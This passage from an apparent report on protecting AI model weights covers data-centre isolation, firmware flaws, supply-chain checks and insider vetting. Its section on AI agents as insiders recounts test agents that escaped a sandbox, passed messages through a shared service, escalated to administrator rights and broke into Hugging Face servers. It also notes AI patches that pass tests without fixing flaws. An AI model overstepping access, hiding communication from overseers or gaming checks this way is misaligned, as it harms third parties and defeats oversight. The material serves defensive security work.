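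There is already some commercial demand for AI in secure rooms. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the cloud company CoreWeave and the defence contractor Leidos plan to run CoreWeave's AI cloud in SCIF-accredited data centres for American intelligence and defence agencies. The project could give data centre companies practice in building such rooms for accelerators, but accreditation for secret material isn't enough to make a building SL5.

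### A data centre designed like a factory

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) applies STPA, a safety-engineering method that starts with the losses a system must prevent and then works out what each part may and may not do. Comer and Young listed the steps in running an AI data centre, removed every unnecessary step and feature, and set rules for the rest. The work is a short slide presentation from March 2026 on an MIT website, though Comer works at RAND and Young at a consultancy.

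| Question | Comer and Young's choice | The SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| When does it have to work? | Intermittently, for users who can wait | Whenever researchers need it |
| What does it run? | Fixed software, with no networking | Signed code that changes with the research, on an air-gapped network |
| What kind of equipment? | Custom and special-purpose | AI accelerators with added security features |
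| What comes in? | Restricted physical inputs | Screened data, tested code, and drives |
| Who is there? | As few people as possible | Researchers in offices, and cleared staff in the machine rooms |

Comer and Young think adding security controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside", and suggest treating the building as a factory. The comparison fits a finished model that works through a queue of questions, where nobody needs to change the code, but it fits research badly.

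The slides contain no costs, speeds or results from an attack on a prototype. They claim that agreeing on the strategy first lets executives act in two days instead of two months, but don't explain how the team measured this. They are useful mainly as a list of things a lab could give up, which it could apply to the least flexible parts of its work, such as long-term storage of old models.

### Who is building prototypes

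The SL5 Task Force's work is the most advanced of the publicly known efforts. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page for applicants to a research training programme, describes plans with frontier labs for a prototype SL5 data centre "this year". Participants would test its physical components, build air gaps and measure how productive researchers are behind them. They would also contribute to AI705, the team's research on physical security for AI data centres.

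*Security Level 5*, the group's profile on the job board Simplify, gives the prototype's name as Project MoAT, its size as 1 to 2 megawatts, and its target date as 2026. If each accelerator and its share of the cooling used 1.5 kilowatts, the prototype could power about 700 to 1,300 accelerators. That would be enough for realistic experiments, but not for training a frontier model. The name and size are uncertain because the profile is the only public source for them.

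Anthropic's job advertisement for a *Security Labs Engineer* describes research projects of about six months, each with criteria for when to stop. One is a mock research environment under extreme isolation "with real measurement of productivity impact". Another tests whether internal researchers can do their work without touching the raw weights. Engineers would work alongside the pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference teams and record where their work breaks down. Anthropic expects some of the projects to fail.

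Intelligence Security Laboratories, a non-profit in Washington, DC, with philanthropic funding, is smaller and less visible. It describes its approach as closer to avionics or reactor control than to business software. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a post that lists open problems in the field, reports that the group is developing highly secure clusters.

None of these organisations appears to have published results from a working prototype. Until one does, nobody outside the labs can tell whether an isolated network would slow research by 10% or 50%.

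### Projects that would settle the open questions

**A prototype enclave that measures lost productivity.** A lab could give two comparable teams the same list of tasks, put one team in a mock enclave, and have them swap halfway through. It would record how long each task takes and where people wait. A simple formula shows what to look for:

time needed = (1 − *f*) + *f* × *s*

Here *f* is the share of work that has to happen in the enclave, and *s* is how many times longer that work takes there. If 30% of the work takes three times as long, the total time is 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6 times the original, a 60% increase. If the lab can move half of that work to the research network, the increase falls to 30%. Deciding which work needs the enclave might therefore matter as much as speeding up code approval.

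*Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a post addressed to labs' chief information security officers, warns that a lab that waits until isolation is urgent will have to force its engineers to use whatever it can put together quickly, which would hurt productivity more than starting early would. It suggests that a lab could try out an air-gapped network in a new office for employees who like to work from home.

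**Training methods that tolerate rare exchanges.** A small team could study this without couriers or secure buildings. It would split one cluster into two simulated sites and train the same open model several times, with exchanges after every step, every 100 steps and every 1,000 steps. It would then publish how much extra computing each version needs to reach the same quality. The team should repeat the test at several model sizes, because a method that works on a small model may not work on a large one. It should also try reinforcement learning with day-old weights, since Thiergart and colleagues have suggested daily exchanges but not tested them.

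**Cheap shielding for racks.** The draft leaves open whether racks need the full 100 decibels of shielding. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* gives a reason to think that less could be enough. The paper is about stopping secret communication from a data centre whose operator may be cheating, but its argument that defences are much cheaper if a slow leak is acceptable also applies to model theft. At 5 kilobits per second, a model with 70 billion parameters, stored in one byte each, would take more than three years to leak. A 1-terabyte model would take about 50 years, or about three if the thief first compressed it to a sixteenth of its size.

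A 256-bit encryption key would leak in a twentieth of a second at the same rate. Cheap shielding may therefore be enough for the weights but not for machines that handle keys, which include the accelerators that decrypt the weights.

A test would need one rack, several grades of shielding and a good receiver. The team would write software that varies the rack's workload to send out as much data as possible, then measure how many bits per second the receiver can recover through each grade. Labs could then compare what each grade costs with how much it reduces the leak. The results would also show how much of the leak travels through the power cables and cooling pipes, which have to pass through any shield.

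## Fewer flaws in the software and hardware that labs depend on

Even an isolated network runs on equipment and code that the lab didn't make. Its servers start up with firmware (software stored in a device's own chips) from the board maker, run an operating system such as Linux, and control their accelerators through the chip maker's drivers. Researchers add training libraries with thousands of outside contributors, and the network equipment that enforces an egress limit has its own firmware. A flaw in any of these can let an intruder bypass the defences that depend on it.

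In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model so they can find flaws in important software. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which it said underpin much of the internet and much of its own infrastructure. The flaws Anthropic has since made public include serious ones in Linux, the encryption library OpenSSL, and Firecracker, which keeps different users' programs apart on a shared machine.

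### From one management chip to the whole server

Nearly every business server contains a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer with its own firmware, operating system and network address. Administrators use it to restart the server, update it or replace its operating system, even when the server itself is off. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026) reports that one login to the BMC gives control of the server's keyboard, power, firmware updates and startup disk.

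HD Moore, who founded the security firm runZero, scanned for these chips and presented the results in August 2026. TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* reports that more than 86,000 had management services open to the internet, and 54% of those had at least one critical flaw. Of 126,761 chips inside company networks, nearly 29% had one. The figure for internal networks matters more for a lab, which is unlikely to connect these chips to the internet but has to plan for an intruder already inside its network. The newly found flaws also affected some Nvidia systems.

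If an intruder takes over the management chip of an inference server, the effect on the lab's other defences depends mostly on what else the intruder can reach from there.

| Defence | What the intruder could do | What could still protect the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The server's operating system | Restart the server with different software, or alter firmware so that the intrusion survives a clean installation | Startup checks, if the firmware that performs them is sound |
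| Confidential computing | Try to load the weights with altered software | The key server, which withholds the key if the attestation doesn't match |
| Egress limit | Raise the cap, if the same management network controls the network equipment | A cap in separate hardware that no password can raise |
| Inference verification | Tamper with the verification server too, if it is on the same management network | A verification server that the lab manages separately |

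Several otherwise independent defences could therefore fail together if they share a management network. Moore recommends putting each chip's network connection on its own isolated segment, blocking access to the chip from the server itself, and switching off the old management protocol behind many of the flaws. He also released OOBscan, a free scanner that a lab could use to check its servers.

Fixing the firmware can take much longer. A flaw made public in January 2025 let altered firmware pass the signature check on management chips in Supermicro servers. The security firm Binarly got around the first two rounds of fixes, and *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) says Supermicro needed more than a year and three full release cycles to fix the flaw. SecurityWeek reported that one of the related flaws also bypassed the root of trust, the hardware feature meant to ensure the firmware is genuine.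 An attacker could have gained lasting control of both the management chip and the main operating system, though Supermicro knew of no actual attacks.

The firmware that starts the main processor has similar problems. *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat* (Harper, 2026) describes a flaw that became public in October 2026. According to Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026), the flaw had a severity rating of 9.5 out of 10 and affected firmware that most server makers use.

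AI data centres may be more exposed than ordinary ones because their machines work together so closely. Lava Labs ranked compromised firmware and hardware first among ten risks to these data centres, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured*. The top five risks are all below the operating system, where they are hard to detect and can affect a whole cluster.

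### Rewriting code in safer languages

Much of this software is written in C, a language that lets a program write outside the memory set aside for it. In *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, Wallach (2026) describes a program that reserves eight characters for a password and stores the result of the password check nearby. A longer password can overwrite that result, so the program accepts a wrong password. Wallach, a manager at the US defence research agency DARPA, says roughly 70% of reported flaws in critical systems such as Chrome and Windows involve memory errors. The language Rust prevents most of these errors by rejecting unsafe programs before they can run.

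The obstacle is the cost of rewriting old code. Wallach cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion for a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. His programme, TRACTOR, aims to automate the rewriting and produce code as good as a skilled Rust programmer's, according to DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust*. It began in June 2025 with six teams. *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (Barrett-Wilt, 2025) reports that one team, from four universities, received $5 million. In early 2026, Wallach said DARPA had tested the teams only on small programs written for the tests, and that it was too early to say who was ahead.

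The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, wants to move straight to large-scale use. Its *The Great Refactor* (2025) proposes a non-profit that would use AI to translate 100 million lines of important open-source code before 2030 for about $100 million. That is about $1 a line, a thousandth of the industry estimate, so the plan depends on AI doing nearly all the work. The non-profit would start with widely used libraries that have few maintainers and good tests. This is still a plan, but IFP says Herbie Bradley, who wrote the proposal, has grants to explore founding the non-profit.

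Smaller, manual rewrites have already reached many users. The non-profit ISRG (2026) reports that its Rust version of sudo, the program that grants administrator rights on Linux, became the default in Ubuntu in late 2025. Google has rewritten sensitive parts of Android over several years, and IFP says memory errors fell from 76% to 24% of Android's flaws in six years.

Checking a translation is harder than producing one. Old code often has few tests and no description of what it should do apart from the code itself, so its maintainers may not switch even to a good translation. Rust stops the kind of memory error behind the October 2026 boot flaw, but it doesn't prevent mistakes in a program's logic. The Supermicro flaws, for example, came from bad rules about which parts of an update to check, and could have occurred in Rust too.

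### Proving that small components work

Formal verification can catch errors of logic. Engineers specify precisely what a program must do, then write a mathematical proof, checked by a computer, that the code always does it. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel that isolates the programs on a machine from one another. In 2009 its developers completed a proof that about 8,700 lines of C matched their specification. The proof took around 20 person-years, including work on the tools.

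At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years, and Linux has tens of millions. But some components that protect weights could be very small. Rinberg estimated that an egress limiter would need fewer than 200 lines, which would take about half a person-year. A reader for drives that enter a weight enclave, or the part of a key server that decides whether to release a key, might also be small enough. These are the best components for a lab to work on, because a mistake in any of them could expose the whole model.

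The proof shows only that the software meets its specification, and it assumes that the hardware works as described. If the specification doesn't forbid raising the cap remotely, a verified egress limiter could still let an intruder raise it that way.

The research company Galois, which earlier proved that parts of an encryption library used by Amazon are correct, is now working on TRACTOR. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* describes a system that combines AI with conventional program analysis to translate C step by step, and a second tool that checks the result is correct. Atlas Computing, a non-profit, works on AI tools that help people write specifications and check code against them. If AI comes to write most proofs, deciding what to prove will be a larger share of the work. Atlas's chief executive, Evan Miyazono, contributed to the SL5 draft.

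### Chips and programs that outsiders can check

Before a lab can rely on a verified program, it has to know that its servers are running that program. Root-of-trust chips help confirm this, but most makers keep their designs secret. OpenTitan, a project that Google and several partners started in 2019, publishes its design so that anyone can look for mistakes or hidden functions. In 2024 it announced the first commercially available chip with an open-source design. The start-up zeroRISC sells products and services based on OpenTitan, and its chief executive, Dominic Rizzo, contributed to the SL5 draft.

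An open design helps only if competent people examine it. *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) announced critical flaws in OpenBMC, which is open-source software for management chips. The flaws let attackers bypass the login and gain extra privileges. Publishing a chip's design also can't prove that the factory followed it, and a root of trust on the server's board doesn't reveal what the secret firmware inside an NVIDIA accelerator does.

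Reproducible builds can reveal tampering in software, as inspection might in chips. Programmers write source code, and a build server turns it into the file that machines run. An intruder who controls the build server can add code to the file that isn't in the source, as happened at SolarWinds. With reproducible builds, the same source always produces exactly the same file, so people can compare files built on different servers. To avoid detection, an intruder would have to compromise all of those servers in the same way.

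Ordinary builds often differ for harmless reasons, such as a date stamp or the order of files, and engineers have to remove each cause. The Debian project, which produces a widely used version of Linux, has done this for more than 90% of its packages, so a lab could get much of its basic software in reproducible form. It can't do the same for an accelerator driver if the maker won't release the source. Reproducible builds also don't catch malicious code that is already in the source.

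### AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

In 2026 AI made flaws much easier to find. The public catalogue of flaws had gained 93,450 entries for the year by 9 November, according to the security firm VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It gained roughly 48,000 in all of 2025.

Far fewer flaws get fixed. These are the figures for the open-source flaws that Anthropic's models had found by 2 November 2026:

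| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Patched, according to Anthropic's dashboard | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger | 217 |

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, compares the 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger with 4,866 others that had been reported to maintainers but were not marked as fixed. By that count, about 4% were fixed, or 12% using the dashboard's figure of 629 fixes. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had already noticed the mismatch between the two sources in September, when the dashboard listed 421 patches and the ledger listed 202.

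Fixing also appears much faster by the dashboard's count than by the ledger's. Between September and November, the ledger gained 15 fixes, which VulnCheck calls damning, while the dashboard gained 208. The models found nearly 12,000 more possible flaws in the same period, far more than were fixed by either count. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that the ledger leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. A company that controls its own code may well be patching much faster than volunteers can.

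The main bottleneck is people's time. Security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic has also sent maintainers thousands of reports without that review. The maintainer of curl, a data-transfer tool, found that 19 of 34 reports were not vulnerabilities and six were minor, and had not finished assessing the other nine. Anthropic's model rated 91.5% of one set of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% of them those ratings. A lab that sends unreviewed AI findings to volunteer maintainers could slow down the repairs it needs.

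### Patching before an attacker arrives

A simple formula shows what the flood of findings means for a lab:

unpatched flaws at any time = new flaws per month × months needed to patch each one

If 20 new flaws a month affect a lab's servers and each takes three months to patch, the lab has about 60 unpatched flaws at any time. If new flaws double to 40 a month, the lab has to patch each one in six weeks to stay at 60. Three months is a realistic starting point because flaws that attackers already exploit typically take that long to patch, according to Moody's, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026.

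A published patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. The lab then has to test and install the patch before someone exploits the flaw. This could take longer in a weight enclave, where all code needs testing and signing, though the air gap makes most flaws harder to reach. Removing software the enclave doesn't need leaves the lab with fewer programs to patch.

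AI can write patches too, but people still need to check them. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious, complex flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and didn't wrongly change the program's behaviour. Both models had low success rates. They often fixed only some of the vulnerable code or added checks that passed the tests without removing the cause. A test on six difficult flaws is weak evidence about routine repairs, and stronger models have come out since, but the result is a reason not to install AI-written patches automatically.

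IFP argues that cheap AI labour can shift the balance towards defenders. A defender has the source code, can search it for flaws before release, and can remove a whole class of them by rewriting it. An attacker who finds a flaw can no longer use it once everyone has installed the fix. There is also little sign so far that attackers are using the flaws Anthropic found. VulnCheck had tracked 442 of them and knew of attacks on only two, although a state could use a flaw for years without anyone noticing.

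The argument is convincing for small programs that a lab controls and can replace within days. It is much weaker for firmware, because the lab has to wait for a supplier's fix and then restart thousands of machines. The Supermicro repair took a year, and attackers can also use AI during a delay like that. For now, AI probably helps whoever can act on its findings fastest, so a lab that wants the advantage needs to repair flaws faster as well as search for them.

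### Supply-chain checks

A lab could patch everything and still install a chip that someone altered before delivery. The SL5 draft addresses this risk with supply-chain controls, most of which Thiergart and colleagues base on existing NIST guidance.

| Control | What the lab or its supplier does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier inventory | Records each direct supplier, what it provides, which systems use it and how critical they are | The weak point may be a supplier's own supplier |
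| Inspection | Examines critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests | A small change inside a complex chip is hard to see |
| Tamper detection | Chip makers protect accelerators during design, manufacture and assembly | The lab has to rely on work it can't observe |
| Counterfeit checks | Buys from approved suppliers and manufacturers, and tests for fakes | A genuine manufacturer can also be compromised |

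Under the draft, labs should pass their security requirements down to subcontractors, look into suppliers two or three steps up the supply chain, and have several sources for each critical part where feasible. Leading accelerators have few alternatives, so labs may take other precautions for them instead. The US government's Trusted Foundry programme certifies chip makers, but a private company can use it only as a government contractor.

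Inspecting a sample of chips works well against widespread tampering. If someone has altered 1% of a delivery of 10,000 accelerators, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. If they have altered only one, the chance is 3%. A state that wants to steal weights may need only one, so the lab also has to limit what a single altered chip can reach. Even when the sample includes an altered chip, the test may miss the change.

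The draft is less detailed here than on networks or buildings. Many of its instructions are just to apply the NIST guidance, and they don't specify how many chips to inspect or how small a change the inspection should detect. A useful project would be to alter a few accelerators or server boards, mix them with normal ones, and measure which changes each inspection method finds and how much it costs.

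### Work that general funding will not cover

Most of the work on safer code will benefit AI labs without any special effort from them. Governments, large technology companies and foundations already pay for much of it, though the small libraries that IFP wants to rewrite are still short of money. The work specific to AI labs has had less attention.

| Area | General work under way | What an AI lab needs in addition |
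|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe code | TRACTOR, ISRG, Google | Safer accelerator drivers and software that reads training data |
| Formal proof | seL4, Galois, Atlas Computing | Proofs for egress limiters, drive readers and key servers |
| Open security chips | OpenTitan, zeroRISC | The same openness inside accelerators |
| Reproducible builds | Debian and other open-source projects | Reproducible versions of the programs that load and decrypt weights |
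| Management chips | runZero, Binarly | Reviews of the firmware in accelerator servers, and separate management networks |

Labs could help general security projects choose which software to fix first. Each lab could list the third-party software that runs on its inference servers and mark which programs handle data from outside the lab, since Wallach considers the code that reads such data the best place to start. Several labs could then publish a combined list without revealing which lab uses which program. The Great Refactor or a similar group would then know which libraries to rewrite first, and the labs could pay for rewriting any that only labs depend on.

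An egress limiter would be a good first project for formal proof. A small team could publish the specification, code and proof, then invite outsiders to try to get more data through than the limit allows. Every lab needs the same basic function and none would gain a commercial advantage by keeping it secret, so they could share the cost.

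## Limiting what insiders, contractors and AI agents can reach

Fixing flaws does not stop people who have permission to use a system, or who borrow someone else's. In April 2026, a few members of a private online forum began using Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected companies because of its hacking ability. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) relied on one unnamed person and documents its reporters had seen. According to that person, the group gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model and had used it regularly since.

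Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that the group used the access of one member, an outside contractor for Anthropic. They guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The users reportedly did not carry out cyberattacks with the model.

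Anthropic confirmed much less, telling Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". That statement did not mention Mercor or explain how the users found the model. Neither account describes a theft of weights. The group was using the model on servers it didn't control, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access.

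Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, stole documents rather than a model. According to ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential AI material to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, then downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, two weeks before he resigned. As plain text, 2,000 pages take up about 6 megabytes, so copying them would not have triggered an egress limit.

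In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August the judge acquitted him of espionage but upheld the trade secret convictions. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found no proof that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. If the judge's description is right, a disorganised thief with ordinary staff access kept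 copying files for eleven months at one of the world's most experienced technology companies.

### One request to copy the weights

Labs use several controls to limit what a single person can do. Suppose an engineer needs to copy a finished model from the training cluster to a new group of inference servers.

1. The engineer opens a transfer tool on a company laptop. The laptop runs only programs on the lab's list of permitted software, so a malicious program from a forged email won't start. A flaw in a permitted program could still let an intruder in.
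2. The engineer logs in with a password and touches a hardware key, a small device that signs a one-time message from the lab's login page. A thief who has tricked the engineer into revealing the password still can't produce the signature.
3. The access system checks the engineer's role. Under the principle of least privilege, each person and program has only the access that their current work requires. This engineer may ask to send this model to these servers, but not to a personal account.
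4. The engineer enters a reason, and a second person has to approve the request before anything moves. This is two-party authorisation.
5. The system issues a credential that works only for this transfer and expires after two hours. A thief who finds it the following week can't use it.
6. Each machine reports what happened to a separate log server, which accepts new records but has no command for changing old ones. Every record contains a hash of the one before it, so anyone who deletes or edits a record breaks the chain.

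The fourth step depends most on people's attention. Someone who approves dozens of requests a day may stop reading them, so each request should show the file's destination and size. In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues require at least one of the two approvers to be a weight custodian, and suggest using cryptography to enforce two-person approval. In a simple version, the lab combines the decryption key with a random number of the same length. One person gets the random number and the other gets the result, and neither piece alone reveals anything about the key.

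Nevo's calculation for 50 people, each 98% certain not to leak the weights, gave a 64% chance of at least one leak. If a theft needs two disloyal people out of *n*, the chance that the lab employs at least two is:

1 − 0.98^*n* − *n* × 0.02 × 0.98^(*n*−1)

| People with access | Chance of at least one disloyal person | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 26% |
| 10 | 18% | 1.6% |

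The last column overstates the risk because two disloyal employees would have to find each other and agree to cooperate. A lab can make that harder by rotating the people who approve requests. The column also understates the risk because a single thief could deceive a careless approver. The two measures still work far better together than separately. Requiring a second person cuts the risk by more than half when 50 people have access, and by about 90% when 10 do.

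### What Anthropic had in place in 2025

When Anthropic introduced its stricter security rules in May 2025, it described a system similar to the one above. An employee who needed access to weights had to use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expired automatically. Company devices ran only permitted programs, a restriction that Anthropic said blocked "less sophisticated malware".

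Anthropic also required extra reviews for some changes to security code and used Claude to help review routine ones. It collected security logs in one place for automated analysis and set up decoy systems that no honest employee would have a reason to open. Partners that ran its models had to have equivalent protections, including access approval and audit logs. If Bloomberg's account of the Mythos case is accurate, either a partner's controls fell short eleven months later or the contractor's permission covered more than the job required.

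These rules already contained the exception for insiders with access to systems that process weights, which Anthropic repeated in 2026. The exception also covered people who could only request temporary access and employees whom a state had compromised. The two-party system therefore makes theft harder for people who can handle the weights, but Anthropic did not promise that it would stop them. Anthropic also said it was still working to reduce exceptions to its controls and ways of bypassing them.

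### Deciding whom to trust

The SL5 draft assigns every position at a lab a sensitivity level based on its access to covered models and critical security systems. The five levels range from SenL-1, for ordinary corporate staff, to SenL-5, for weight custodians.

| Level | Vetting and monitoring | Obligations the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Baseline checks at SenL-1, which the lab repeats every 18 months; periodic criminal record checks and account audits | A non-disclosure agreement and acceptance of monitoring |
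| SenL-3 | Deeper checks and closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Verified interviews with the employee and with referees | Acknowledging the two-party rule; giving notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | The same interviews; new screening every 13 months; intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving the lab |

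Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", a long questionnaire modelled on the form the US government uses for security clearances. The lab can check the answers only against sources a private company may lawfully use. It also can't grant a real clearance, because, according to RAND, a government agency has to sponsor the applicant.

Some background checks are legal only under conditions that defeat their purpose. Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California, where an employer that pays an outside firm to investigate someone must tell them the nature and scope of the inquiry, get their written consent and let them request a copy of the report. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* quotes US Senate testimony by Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage. Lyons argued that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because candidates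 should not see counterintelligence assessments of themselves.

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can counter the threat SL5 assumes. A foreign intelligence service can choose or prepare a recruit with a clean public record, and any evidence against them may exist only in government files. The draft therefore relies heavily on two-party rules, and suggests that labs may need classified contracts, shared government information or a new law. In a preview of the standard's next version, the SL5 Task Force describes two options. A formal partnership with the government would give the strongest assurance but might need new legal authority. Labs could instead adopt the SenL system without the government, though it would work better with government information.

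A US presidential memorandum from June 2026 lists personnel vetting among the ways security agencies may help AI companies. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about access. That would get around the California rule, but an employee who lost access might never learn why or have a chance to correct a mistake.

### What the checks cost

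A lab that vets strictly could lose many of its best candidates. Just Security cites an estimate that, in July 2023, roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. It also cites a finding that 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China. Treating nationality as a warning sign would alienate people the lab needs and might push them to work for competitors abroad.

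Such a restriction can come abruptly. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, including people inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees' access. The department lifted the order on 30 June.

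Just Security favors vetting people by their conduct and contacts, such as regular travel to certain countries or business ties there, with deeper checks for those who could do more harm. Most employees would need only a check of their legal status and of government watch lists. The few who can move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face the closest scrutiny. This fits well with least privilege, because people who lose unnecessary access also avoid the most intrusive vetting.

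Monitoring staff to catch thieves also affects honest employees. According to US government guidance reproduced in the SL5 draft, disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues precede some insider crimes, but using personnel records to look for them raises significant privacy concerns. In a lab of 2,000 people with one thief, a system that wrongly flagged 1% of honest staff each year would put about 20 innocent people under suspicion. Some might only have argued with a manager about safety. A lab could limit the damage by monitoring what people do with weights and keys much more closely than their messages to one another, and by having someone outside the employee's team review each alert.

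### AI agents as insiders

AI agents now write most of the code at some labs. To do this, an agent needs credentials to read code, install software packages, start experiments and submit changes. This gives it much the same access as a junior engineer, but a lab may run thousands of agents at once, day and night. A lab can't check an agent's references or deter it with the threat of prosecution, so it has to rely on limiting what each agent can reach.

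Limits on what AI agents could reach failed at OpenAI in July 2026, while it was running its own agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The test environment was meant to have no direct internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents could install software through an internal service called Artifactory, and OpenAI had given many of them the same credential for it.

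The trouble had started in May, during training, when an agent that needed a missing file used the shared credential to leave a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and replied, and agents began using the service to exchange messages. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory. In late June they exploited another flaw to give their ordinary credential administrator rights.

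OpenAI had several warnings. Around the end of May, one internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on duty advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents overloaded Artifactory, OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and removed the shared credential from new work. It resumed the tests two days later, and by 8 July agents had found another way out.

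The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold answers to their test. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on a new message board. The next day an agent uploaded a dataset that made one of Hugging Face's servers reveal confidential files, including a credential for its internal systems. Agents eventually ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one server to administrator-level control across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

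Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the intrusion from the victim's side. The company's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, and its staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials. They found no sign that the attacker had altered public models or datasets. Hugging Face did not know whose model was responsible when it published this account on 16 July.

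OpenAI didn't know either. It contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer. On 19 July an alarm led OpenAI to agents that had taken control of a cluster on its own network, and it found Hugging Face credentials among their files. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel those credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them (Willison 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounting an OpenAI talk). In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

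The agents were looking for test answers rather than weights. But inside OpenAI they also obtained access tokens for the service that stores the company's secrets, and a weight thief would want the same access. OpenAI later found that its normal product instructions can make models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during this test. The incident is therefore stronger evidence about research environments, where labs run unfinished models close to valuable files, than about agents doing everyday coding.

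### Narrow, short-lived credentials for agents

OpenAI concluded that least privilege and separation matter as much as ever, but that no single control is fully dependable. The incident shows how much it could have helped to restrict credentials more tightly, and where that would have failed.

| What the agents did | What would have made it harder | How they might still have succeeded |
|---|---|---|
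| Left one another notes with a shared credential | A separate, read-only credential for each agent | They later wrote messages in folder names, through a route that needed no login |
| Used Hugging Face tokens from a public dataset | Tokens that expire within hours | By finding a token before it expired |
| Spread from one Hugging Face server to whole clusters | Server accounts that reach only what their own job needs | Through unknown flaws in the software that separates the servers |
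| Made their own administrator tokens with a stolen signing key | A signing key that never leaves a hardware module | By tricking the module into signing a forged token |

The last row describes a limit on the whole approach, because short-lived credentials don't help if an intruder has the key that issues new ones. On 19 July, agents in a separate test found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to become administrators again.

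A useful project would be an open-source service that issues an agent a new credential for each task. The credential would name the agent, list the permitted actions and expire when the task should be finished. For example, an agent fixing a bug might have an hour to read one code repository and propose a change, but not be allowed to approve the change. To choose the limits, a lab could record which permissions its agents use for a month, remove the rest, and measure how often agents then get stuck. If agents constantly request more permissions, people will start approving the requests without reading them. The service should also stop one agent from approving another's request when both run on the same model, because they may make the same mistake.

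### Research tools that keep the weights out of reach

A lab could provide the narrow interface that RAND recommends by building tools that do the work on the server and return only the result. A researcher might send in training examples and receive test scores for the adjusted model, or ask which internal values change between two questions and receive a short table.

The lab could begin by sorting a few months of requests for weights by purpose, then build a tool for the most common purpose and see how many people still need direct access. Any such tool should not return raw weights, because someone who can request any single weight can write a program to request them all, one at a time. It should also cap the total data each person can take out.

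### AI review of access logs

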